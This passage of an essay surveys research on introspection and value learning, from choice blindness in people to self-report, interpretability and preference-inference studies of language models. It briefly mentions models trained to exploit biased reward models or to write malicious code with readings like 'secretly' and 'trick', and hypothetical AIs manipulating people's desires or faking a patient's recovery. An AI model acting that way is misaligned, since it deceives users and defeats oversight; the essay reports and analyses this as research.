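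Participants noticed 44% of the reversals of general principles and 50% of the reversals of topical issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original rating. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Participants noticed more often when their original rating was more extreme, but even at the ends of the scale, 31% of reversals went unnoticed.

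This can be explained without assuming that people don't know what they value. They may have trusted the form over a vague memory of their answer, since a person's own mark on a form is normally good evidence of what they think. They may also have had no settled view to report. *People confabulate with high confidence* gives a similar explanation, linking confident invented explanations to decisions with weak internal support. It tries to reconcile choice blindness, which other researchers have also found in economic and political decisions, with evidence that people often do know what drives their choices.

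### How well people know their own weights

Much of that evidence concerns choices in which people weigh several things at once. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The standard model of such a choice gives a home the value

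$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is how the home scores on attribute *i*, and $w_i$ is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchens 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to them. One that scores 0.5 and 1.0 is worth 0.575, so they choose the larger home. With enough choices, a computer can estimate the weights without asking the person.

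People don't always choose this way. Some, for example, consider only one attribute or count how many favour each home. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants used the standard method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, and so may have marked accurate reports as wrong. The new study fitted several methods to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting weights with the weights the person reported.

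The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a study of choices between real films, it was 0.57. Some people scored well because they had used only one attribute and could name it. Without them, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, such as reporting every weight as half its true size, but the differences between reported and fitted weights were also small. On a scale from −1 to 1, they were about 0.13 in the studies of homes and 0.21 in the study of films.

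People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method, compared with about one in six expected from guessing. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted the figure for homes almost exactly, but they expected the average correlation for the weights to be 0.44. Only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

To test whether people could have inferred their weights by remembering what they chose, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers according to how accurately they worked out the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though only the observers were paid for accuracy. Observers who were demographically similar to the person they judged did no better than the others. Participants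 could still have used private knowledge, such as memories of house-hunting, but those with more experience of such choices were no more accurate.

People did better than observers, which counts against Nisbett and Wilson because they attributed even correct reports to theories that anyone could apply. The high accuracy alone does not contradict them, since they predicted that people would be right when an influence was obvious and a plausible cause, as size and kitchen quality both are.

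The conditions were also unusually favourable to accurate reports, because a table listed all nine attributes and the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. People choosing stockings from a counter have no table that lists position as an attribute. Accuracy in the study with the table varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate than others. So people can often report how much weight they give to factors they know they are considering, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether a particular report is correct.

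### Where a want came from

A participant may correctly report that size matters most to them without knowing why. The preference might come from growing up in a crowded flat, or from friends. Morris and colleagues compared reports only with choices, so the source of a preference did not affect the score.

Experiments that change people's attitudes and then ask them about the change come closest to testing whether people know where their wants come from. Nisbett and Wilson describe one that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. High-school students recorded their views on bussing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, each student discussed the issue with two others who shared their view and a fourth who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite side. Most students who had supported bussing came to oppose it.

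The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that they could check the answers. On average, the former supporters recalled that they had opposed bussing all along, and recalled stronger opposition than the students who really had opposed it. No student said that the discussion had changed their position, although many said it had made them more aware of the issues or given them further support for what they already thought. Students in a control group remembered their opinions accurately.

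Bem and McConnell found something similar in 1970 when they had people write essays against their own views. Those who believed they had written freely moved towards the position in the essay, then reported that they had held the new view a week earlier.

A person who doesn't know that their opinion has changed can't know what changed it. In these experiments the cause was recent, lasted at most a few hours and happened while the participants were paying attention. If people can miss a cause like that, they are unlikely to notice the effect of thousands of small rewards and remarks spread over a childhood. However, the experiments concerned opinions on particular issues, and a commitment to honesty may not change as easily. The experiments also tested memory as much as introspection.

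People remember some of the events that shaped them. Someone who stopped eating meat after reading a book about factory farms may be right that the book was the cause. But they infer this much as a biographer would, from the order of events and a theory about how such books affect readers. They can't repeat the year without the book to see whether they would have stopped anyway. The same problem arises when someone attributes their love of cake to their grandmother's baking, since many people whose grandmothers never baked also love cake.

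A choice can also produce the preference that seems to explain it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that in several studies people came to like an option more after choosing it and to like the rejected option less, though other researchers dispute this. If the effect is real, someone who explains a choice by how much they like the chosen option may be describing their preference correctly but mistaking an effect of the choice for its cause.

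People cannot introspect at all on some of the processes that produced their goals. Natural selection shaped the brain's reward circuitry before they were born, so they have no experience of it to examine. They can learn about it only from biology, so a correct report of it is not evidence of introspection. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately people can identify the origins of their deeper values, and we can infer very little about this from the accuracy that Morris and colleagues found for weights.

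### Giving a model preferences and asking about them

Researchers can give a language model a preference, record how they did it, and then ask the model what it prefers. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) built on two earlier experiments that used language models' reports about themselves.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Both results suggest that a model has information about itself that other models lack. But a model could succeed by working out its answer internally and then describing it, which would not require any information about why it gives that answer.

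In the other experiment, reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as taking risks, and then asked them to describe themselves. The models reported the tendency with significant accuracy, although Plunkett and colleagues explain that nothing in the prompt revealed it. The training examples showed the behaviour but did not describe the model as a risk-taker.

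Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, but never included the weights in the training data.

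After this training, the models' choices largely followed the weights. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights fitted to their choices. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlation was 0.10 or less. Common sense about flats therefore can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have looked back at their earlier choices, because those were not in the conversation.

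The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas of what each would prefer.

| | Correlation before training to report | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, trained preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
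| GPT-4o, existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o mini, existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers had not installed. This is encouraging, but these preferences are easier to guess, because most characters would plausibly like a larger flat. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' accuracy with the correlation of about 0.80 in people. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figures pool attributes from many kinds of choice.

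It's also unclear whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model something like "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which then influenced both its choices and its answers. The answers would then be correct even if the model never examined how it chose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on this. Both their study and the one on people estimate the "true" weights from behaviour, so an accurate report matches the behavioural objective but doesn't show that the network or the brain contains a list of weights.

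### What a model is ready to say

Researchers can examine the link between a report and a network's internal activity more directly. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activity that a model is ready to put into words, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on an average over many contexts:

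$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's activity in layer ℓ at token position *t*, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the effects that the activity generally has across contexts. The researchers can then convert any pattern of activity into a ranked list of the words it would tend to make the model say.

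When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent in this list just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, and the model said "Rugby". The changed answer shows that the activity caused the report. Plunkett and colleagues could not establish that their weights caused the reports they studied.

Only a small part of the activity had this effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the network's full representation of a concept into the part that the lens could read, typically 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5%, and had no effect when the researchers stopped it from influencing the readable part.

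A model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top readings. When the researchers asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading. A question can therefore make some information reportable, so an interviewer who doesn't ask may never learn about it.

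The lens sometimes reveals a disposition that doesn't appear in a model's output. In a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words suggest what the models were disposed to do, but not which training examples produced those dispositions.

### From a disposition to the training behind it

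A model that correctly describes itself as a risk-taker could give the same description whether it learned to take risks from examples of risky choices, from rewards, or from documents that portray AIs as reckless. For the model that played Macbeth, researchers drew five weights at random and trained it on 50 choices that followed from them. The model could report all five weights perfectly without knowing how it got them.

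An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a model can name a concept correctly and get its source wrong. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and asked what it detected. When they implanted a concept, such as lightning, the model named it in most trials. When they implanted nothing and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" had already been active while the model read the question. The reply therefore named a concept that was active but falsely claimed that someone had implanted it. The researchers had supplied that claim themselves, much as the experimenters with the photographs supplied the false choice that people went on to explain.

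A model can also be right about its training without relying on introspection. It may have read that companies train language models on a great deal of text and then on human feedback, and so report that its own developers did this. Similarly, a person can read that natural selection favoured a taste for sugar. Neither report explains why this particular model takes risks or why this person prefers cake to chocolate.

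Researchers could test whether models can report how they acquired their preferences by training two copies of a model to have the same preferences in different ways. One copy might learn from Macbeth's choices, and the other from written statements of how much weight he gives each consideration, until the two chose alike. Researchers would then ask each copy how it had learned the preferences. Guessing would be right half the time, so a much better score would suggest that the models had some information about their training. Even then, a copy might infer the answer from a side effect of the training, such as being able to state the weights unusually easily.

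Developers can investigate where a model's disposition came from without relying on the model's account, as Vetter and colleagues did when they found stories about villains in web text. Finding such stories does not prove that they caused the behaviour. To test that, developers could train another copy without the stories and compare the two. This would be expensive for a large model, but people explaining their own values can never make such a comparison.

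## Whether human values can be fully represented

People can often say which considerations mattered to them in a choice, but they have little evidence about how they came to care about those considerations. It is tempting to conclude that nobody could ever write down everything a person values, or build a machine that values the same things. Whether this follows depends on what "fully represented" means. It could mean any of the following:

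- The person can describe all of their values.
- An observer who knew everything the person does, or would do, could work out their values.
- Some function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person values more.
- A simulation of the processes in the person's brain would value whatever the person values.

One of these can be true while another is false. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but few can state the rule they follow. A linguist can work out the rule by listening to them, and a copy of a speaker's brain would follow it even if no linguist had ever worked it out.

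### The argument from inaccessibility

The pessimistic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Processes that a person cannot observe in themselves, such as natural selection and early learning, produced their values.
2. A person can describe only what they can observe in themselves.
3. So no person can fully describe what produced their values.
4. A full description of a value has to include what produced it.
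5. So no person can fully describe their own values.
6. If a person cannot fully describe their values, nothing else can fully represent them.
7. So human values cannot be fully represented.

Step 1 is well supported. Step 2 is too strong, because people also learn about themselves from biology, their friends and observing their own behavior. It holds only for descriptions that rely on introspection alone.

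A value's history is useful evidence about the value but isn't part of it, so Step 4 is wrong to treat the two as the same. Someone can describe a value without knowing its history, just as they can describe a cake without knowing the recipe.

Step 5 is probably true anyway, because people overlook some of their current values as well as the sources of those values. The participants tested by Morris and colleagues had a table of everything relevant to their choice, but nobody has a complete list of what they care about.

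The argument fails at step 6. Morris and colleagues estimated people's weights from their choices alone, so a person's inability to describe a value doesn't stop somebody else from representing it. Lack of conscious access therefore rules out a complete self-description, but separate arguments are needed to show that values can't be recovered from behaviour, written as a function or simulated.

### Why behaviour is not enough

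In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. The planner *p* turns *R* into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π, and any pair of planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π explains the behaviour perfectly.

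Suppose that someone always takes tea when there is a choice between tea and coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the planner chooses | What a helpful AI should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the highest reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

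Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. A person who would pay extra for tea might hate paying extra and always act against their own interests. Saying "I prefer tea" is one more action, and someone who disliked tea but always acted against their own interests would also say it to a waiter. Every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, because the observer can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour anyway. Researchers can remove the ambiguity in the red-door maze by adding a blue door, but they can't identify a person's reward function by observing behaviour in new situations.

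The ambiguity can also cause large losses. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and the AI has no idea which drink the person values. If it serves tea, the person may get −1 when coffee would have given them 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the worst possible loss.

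When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that it doesn't solve the problem. Let −*p* be the planner that does whatever *p* would do if the sign of every reward were reversed. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

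because the two reversals cancel. Reversing both parts takes only a short extra instruction, so if the right explanation takes 10,000 bits, its exact opposite takes barely more.

The rational and indifferent explanations in the table also have counterparts for any person, however complicated, and these are about as simple as any explanation of that person's behaviour can be. Running an explanation's planner on its reward function produces the person's policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Adding a short instruction to that program turns it into an explanation as uninformative as the behavioural objective of a bottle cap, such as "the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and takes the action with the highest reward".

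The right explanation is probably longer than a trivial one, because it would have to record how far each choice falls short of what the person wants, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also depend on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and can change with the order of a researcher's questions. If each extra bit made an explanation half as plausible, and the right one were ten bits longer than a trivial one, the observer would consider it about a thousand times less plausible.

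Armstrong and Mindermann label this last part a conjecture. They also must assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one where the right explanation is a single symbol. But the result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the right explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple, and an AI would serve coffee if it believed the opposite explanation.

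### Assumptions about error

Nobody who watched the tea drinker would think the drinker hated tea. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

Even a simple assumption greatly narrows the possibilities. Suppose the observer assumes that people take the drink they prefer 90% of the time. Someone who prefers tea then has about a 35% chance of taking it ten times in a row, while someone who prefers coffee has a one in ten billion chance of doing so. The assumption excludes the anti-rational planner, and ten choices of tea then strongly favor a preference for tea.

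A wrong assumption about how someone chooses can make the observer confident and mistaken. If the person takes tea only because it is always on the right, as the stocking shoppers favoured the rightmost pair, the observer will be just as sure that they prefer tea. An observer who allows for position effects can swap the cups to check. Researchers have built some biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their inferences in this way, but nobody has a complete list of human biases.

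Assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement makes the tea drinker switch to coffee, they may value coffee in a world with that advertisement, or they may still value tea and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI might gain by manipulating people even if it thinks the new desires are unlikely to reflect what people value, because it could give them desires that are very easy to satisfy.

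Looking inside a person's head could provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She might want his money and think he probably doesn't have the cards, or she might want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he does.

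If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which goal she has. One version estimates her chances of winning from the cards and matches the bet if they are above 50%. The other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if they are below 50%. But a reader would have to know that the variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really refers to Bob's behaviour, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

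### Combining partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's research agenda builds on the idea of looking at mental processes. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which designers supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences.

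The agenda starts from partial preferences. A person has one when they mentally compare two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. These comparisons happen in thought, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't rule out finding them. The AI would estimate how strongly the person holds each preference and combine them all into one utility function.

For example, suppose someone's preference for ordinary tea over herbal tea has a strength of 3, and their desire to sleep well, which favours herbal tea, has a strength of 2. Ordinary tea then wins by 1. But people also have preferences about their preferences. If this person wishes they cared more about their health, the AI might double the weight of sleep to 4, and herbal tea would win by 1. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete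 preferences. After this exercise, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine preferences.

This procedure reaches a definite answer partly because its designers choose one. Armstrong accepts that treating such comparisons as a person's preferences is a normative assumption that no fact about the world requires. Asking about preferences can also create them. Someone who has never compared tea with coffee might picture a large coffee and a small tea and choose the coffee, but choose the tea if they had pictured a small coffee and a large tea. Armstrong would ask only brief hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. This should reduce the questioner's influence, but someone still has to choose the questions.

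One critic values happy experiences but has no idea how to extend that preference to every possible physical system, because nobody knows how to tell which systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet do this. He thinks the difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, which has to establish what a person's concepts refer to.

### Values as a function over outcomes

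Armstrong's agenda is meant to produce a utility function, so it matters whether such a function can express human values. A trivial one always exists, as it does for the bottle cap, but a useful one would have to rank outcomes by what the person cares about.

Some of the numbers in a utility function are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a function reflects a person's ordering of outcomes but is not completely determined by it. This is harmless because a change such as doubling every score doesn't change the person's preferences.

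A more serious objection is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions don't account for this possibility. Suppose someone thinks that neither a career in music nor a career in medicine would be better for them. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for doctors should make medicine seem better, but it probably wouldn't. A single score for each career can't describe this, because one score must be higher than the other or equal to it. A group of utility functions can, if one career counts as better only when every function in the group ranks it higher. So incommensurability is a reason to doubt that one function is enough, but a weak reason to think that mathematics can't represent values.

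*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that preferences fail to capture the rich meaning of human values. Two people might both prefer a letter of apology to an email, one because a letter shows respect and the other because they collect stamps. A longer list of preferences would distinguish them, since only the first would still want a letter without a stamp. But the list would not explain what respect is, and an AI might need to know that to recognise respect in situations the list doesn't cover.

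### The pointers problem

Even a perfectly consistent person's values may be hard to express in terms that anyone else can use. John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), shows this by imagining someone who makes no mistakes and always chooses the action *a* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,\right]$$

Here *X* is the set of variables in *M*, the person's own model of the world, and *u* is their utility function. The expression is the average utility the person expects if they do *a*. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the person infers them rather than senses them directly. For example, eyes detect only light, from which a person infers trees, cars and other people's feelings.

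People's values mostly concern these inferred things, and people care how they really are as well as how they seem. For example, parents want their children to be happy even when the children are out of sight. A person's utility therefore depends on facts the person may never learn, and the person acts on an estimate of it.

Behaviour can't reveal everything a person values. If nothing a person does affects the happiness of strangers on another continent, their choices can't show how much they value it. De Font-Reaulx argues more generally, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

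In theory, enough choices can determine a rational person's utility function. But a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), points out that the relevant theorems require far more choices than anyone could observe. The statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, covers every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. Ten states and ten outcomes alone allow ten billion assignments. Many are absurd, such as getting a cup of tea if it rains and a seat in parliament if it doesn't.

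Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't fill the gaps either. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world low if they notice mass graves on the news, but they overlook a massacre that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news.

The harder problem is that a variable in a person's model may match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy, but other values may depend on the belief in them. The follow-up imagines a community whose members explain honesty, hard work and family loyalty by what would please their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned that ghosts did not exist, they might keep all these values, give up everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out which values they would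 have held anyway. They might not trust their first reaction, so an AI that could predict it perfectly would still not know what they valued.

A variable can also match something in the world imperfectly. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, such as low mood, poor sleep and tiredness, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes them. Suppose an AI models every one of these problems in detail but has no separate variable for depression, and a person asks it to cure their depression. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will treat them less well than it could, but if it keeps its own, the request refers to something that its model doesn't contain. It would be worse still if the AI aimed to convince the person that they had recovered.

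The same difficulty arises when comparing a mesa-objective with a base objective. But sometimes both can be described in common terms. Wentworth notes that trees form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and that examining one tree helps predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could discover the pattern. An AI that learned from human writing probably shares many everyday concepts with people, but this doesn't help when the human concept is mistaken.

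The follow-up suggests that an AI should use whichever model most accurately tracks what people care about, by their own standards of accuracy. Patients already accept something like this when they trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are over their own. The suggestion works well for depression, because patients can see why the psychiatrist knows more, but it helps less with ghosts, because people don't know what a better understanding would look like.

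### Simulating the person

A simulation of a person's brain would avoid much of this difficulty, because it would use the person's own concepts and nobody would have to separate their values from their mistakes. Wentworth considers an AI that purely imitates humans the one major exception to the pointers problem, though it would share human shortcomings. The obstacles to simulating a brain are practical, such as measuring a living brain in enough detail. People's lack of introspective access is not an obstacle, because someone could copy a brain accurately without understanding it.

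Whether a simulation captures human values also depends on what it simulates. Rerunning natural selection from the beginning might produce creatures with quite different values, just as the maze agent would have learned something else if the doors had been blue. A simulation of an adult brain would include the results of all the accidents in that person's history.

A perfect simulation of a person would reproduce their mistakes along with their values, without separating the two. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything that such a simulation would do, and still can't tell what the person wants. The simulation would also let researchers examine the person's internal processes, but they would need assumptions about which of those processes are values. They could run it forward to see what the person would want after more thought, but they would have to decide what kind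 of thinking improves a person's values.

### Whether there is anything definite to represent

People often talk as though they could be wrong about their own values. Someone might say they thought they wanted to be a lawyer until they tried it. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what the person values.

On this account, learning about one's values is much like learning about anything else. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they value opera, and a first visit is unpleasant for 20% of people who value opera and 80% of people who don't. If their first visit is unpleasant, they should lower their estimate to 20%. But if they had a headache that would have spoiled the visit whether or not they valued opera, the visit is not evidence either way, and their estimate should stay at 50%.

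Wentworth and Lorell say that values are fictional in the same sense as Harry Potter. He doesn't exist, but readers can still learn about him and be wrong about him. In this view, people know their values only through reward, as readers know Harry Potter only through books and films.

Steven Byrnes objects that learning about something implies there is a fact to learn and that beliefs gradually approach it. He doubts that people's desires converge on anything. Wentworth replies that his own claim is only about how brains model the world, and that a brain can treat its owner's values as something to discover whether or not there is anything to find.

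Another critic thinks that the disappointed lawyer learned something about law, not about their values, and that someone who gives up a teenage ideal has changed rather than discovered what they valued all along. A comment in the discussion *values are real like harry potter* offers a way to distinguish changing values from discovering them. A person's values have changed unless one set of values describes their rewards over time more compactly than two sets do. For example, somebody who enjoyed loud parties at 20 and quiet dinners at 50 may have valued their friends' company throughout. This is a sensible test, but like Occam's razor, its answer may depend on the language of the description.

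It also doesn't settle which rewards to trust. Suppose a gambler finds slot machines intensely rewarding and wishes he didn't. His enjoyment might be misleading evidence about his values, like the headache at the opera, or it might show that he values gambling. Two people could agree on every fact about his brain and still disagree about which is true.

Wentworth considers such uncertainty ordinary. If temperature is a parameter in a statistical model of a gas, even someone who knew the speed of every molecule would be slightly unsure of the temperature. The comparison is reassuring only if the uncertainty about values is also slight. With enough molecules, almost any reasonable starting assumption leads to nearly the same temperature, but nobody has shown that this kind of agreement holds for the gambler's values.

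A different objection in the same discussion is that the self is the fiction. On this view, the brain uses reward mainly to find more reward, and the conscious story it produces about "me" is useful for dealing with complicated matters such as cooperation. The gambler's wish to stop would then be part of that story. But such wishes sometimes make people stop, so a representation that left them out would predict his behaviour badly.

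Others deny that people have determinate values. On one version of this view, preferences exist only in a model of a person. A human body is a collection of atoms, and an observer explains what it does by attributing preferences to it. Observers can use different models, and there are no "real" preferences outside the models to check them against. Armstrong largely accepts this, which is one reason he describes his procedure as synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

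The word "values" may also stand for a concept that nobody has worked out yet. Utility theory suits a single decision with known options and probabilities, but it has trouble with infinite stakes, repeated decisions and groups of people. One sceptic compares it to the simplest part of formal logic, which is correct and indispensable but far too limited to express most of mathematics. If that is right, we may need a clearer concept of values before we can ask whether they can be fully represented, much as people had to distinguish heat from temperature before they could measure heat.

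People's values could be partly indeterminate and still be possible to represent, just as a map can mark a border as disputed. A representation of the gambler's values could record that he firmly wants to avoid injury, usually prefers tea, and has no settled view of slot machines. But no single utility function would then be the correct one, and a developer who gave an AI one anyway would be deciding questions that the gambler had never settled.

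## Specifying the process instead of the values

In indirect specification, developers define the target values as whatever a certain process would produce, rather than listing what people value, and leave an AI to work out the result. Similarly, someone can bet on "the winner of the next election" without knowing who that will be, because the phrase refers to whoever the election selects.

Lists of values leave things out. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes human psychology as having hundreds of drives and imagines programmers who give an AI rough copies of ten. The AI would ignore the others, so it might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. The programmers might also have chosen the wrong ten, and a fixed list provides no way to correct the mistake.

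A process might also resolve conflicts that a list would only record. Suppose Martin took credit for Nora's work and got the promotion she had expected. Nora wants to see him humiliated and feels he deserves it, but she also wishes she were not someone who valued revenge. A list of her values could include both attitudes without settling whether an AI assistant should help her embarrass Martin if she asks.

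### Extrapolating what someone would want

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The input is a detailed model of each person's mind and whatever else the AI knows. The AI then predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It also predicts which of their desires they would want it to count. The output is whatever these improved people would strongly agree on. A firm preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

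Yudkowsky describes how such a prediction can go wrong. The prediction has "spread" if a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" if they contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

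He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's incomprehensibly advanced future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, that is a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Within days he decided that such rules might not belong in the starting design, because they could make a flawed design hard to replace. He wanted the process to start by working out what other process people would prefer.

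One of his examples is close to Nora's case. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If the AI predicts that this hope would deepen and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the killing out of his volition.

By the same reasoning, the AI would decline to humiliate Martin if Nora's wish to be forgiving would grow stronger as she learned and reflected. It would also consider whether Martin had really taken credit for her work. But if Nora wishes to be forgiving only to impress a friend, the AI might predict that she would drop the wish once she realised this, and keep the desire for revenge.

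### Whether any improved self is the right one

Ideal-advisor theories in ethics apply a similar idea to one person at a time. They hold that what is good for someone is what an improved version of them, usually well informed and clear-thinking, would want for them. In many of these theories, the improved self's attitudes make the thing good rather than just reveal that it is. On those theories, there is no separate fact about what is good for the person that we could use to check whether the improvement went well.

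The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to such views, argues that different ways of improving a person could produce different values and that none of these ways has special authority. Giving the person full information seems the most neutral improvement, but a mind might have to be the size of a galaxy to hold it all. He imagines meeting such a version of himself, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being sees something precious or has become an alien.

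The order in which someone learns things could matter too. Suppose Nora reads a memoir by a woman who forgave her attacker, and then a history of bullies whom nobody dared to punish. The memoir might persuade her that revenge is a trap, so that she reads the history as a case for better courts. If she reads the history first, she might see the memoir as an account of surrender. She ends up with the same information either way. And even if Nora knew everything about Martin and herself, she could still be torn.

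Another option is to use whatever procedure Nora favours now. But she may be torn about procedures as well, and this option doesn't allow for her being wrong about them. It may also give too much weight to what she wants to want. She wants both to be forgiving and to take revenge, and it takes an argument to show that the first desire should overrule the second.

Letting the improved Nora choose the procedure that improves her is circular, and too many procedures would be approved by the person they produce. For example, if a cult brainwashed someone into loving paperclips, that person could sincerely describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

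Perhaps most reasonable procedures would lead to similar values. Even if they didn't, the resulting values might overlap enough to be useful. Hardly any plausible version of Nora would devote her life to eating bricks. Perhaps none would want Martin dead, though they might disagree about whether his colleagues should hear what he did.

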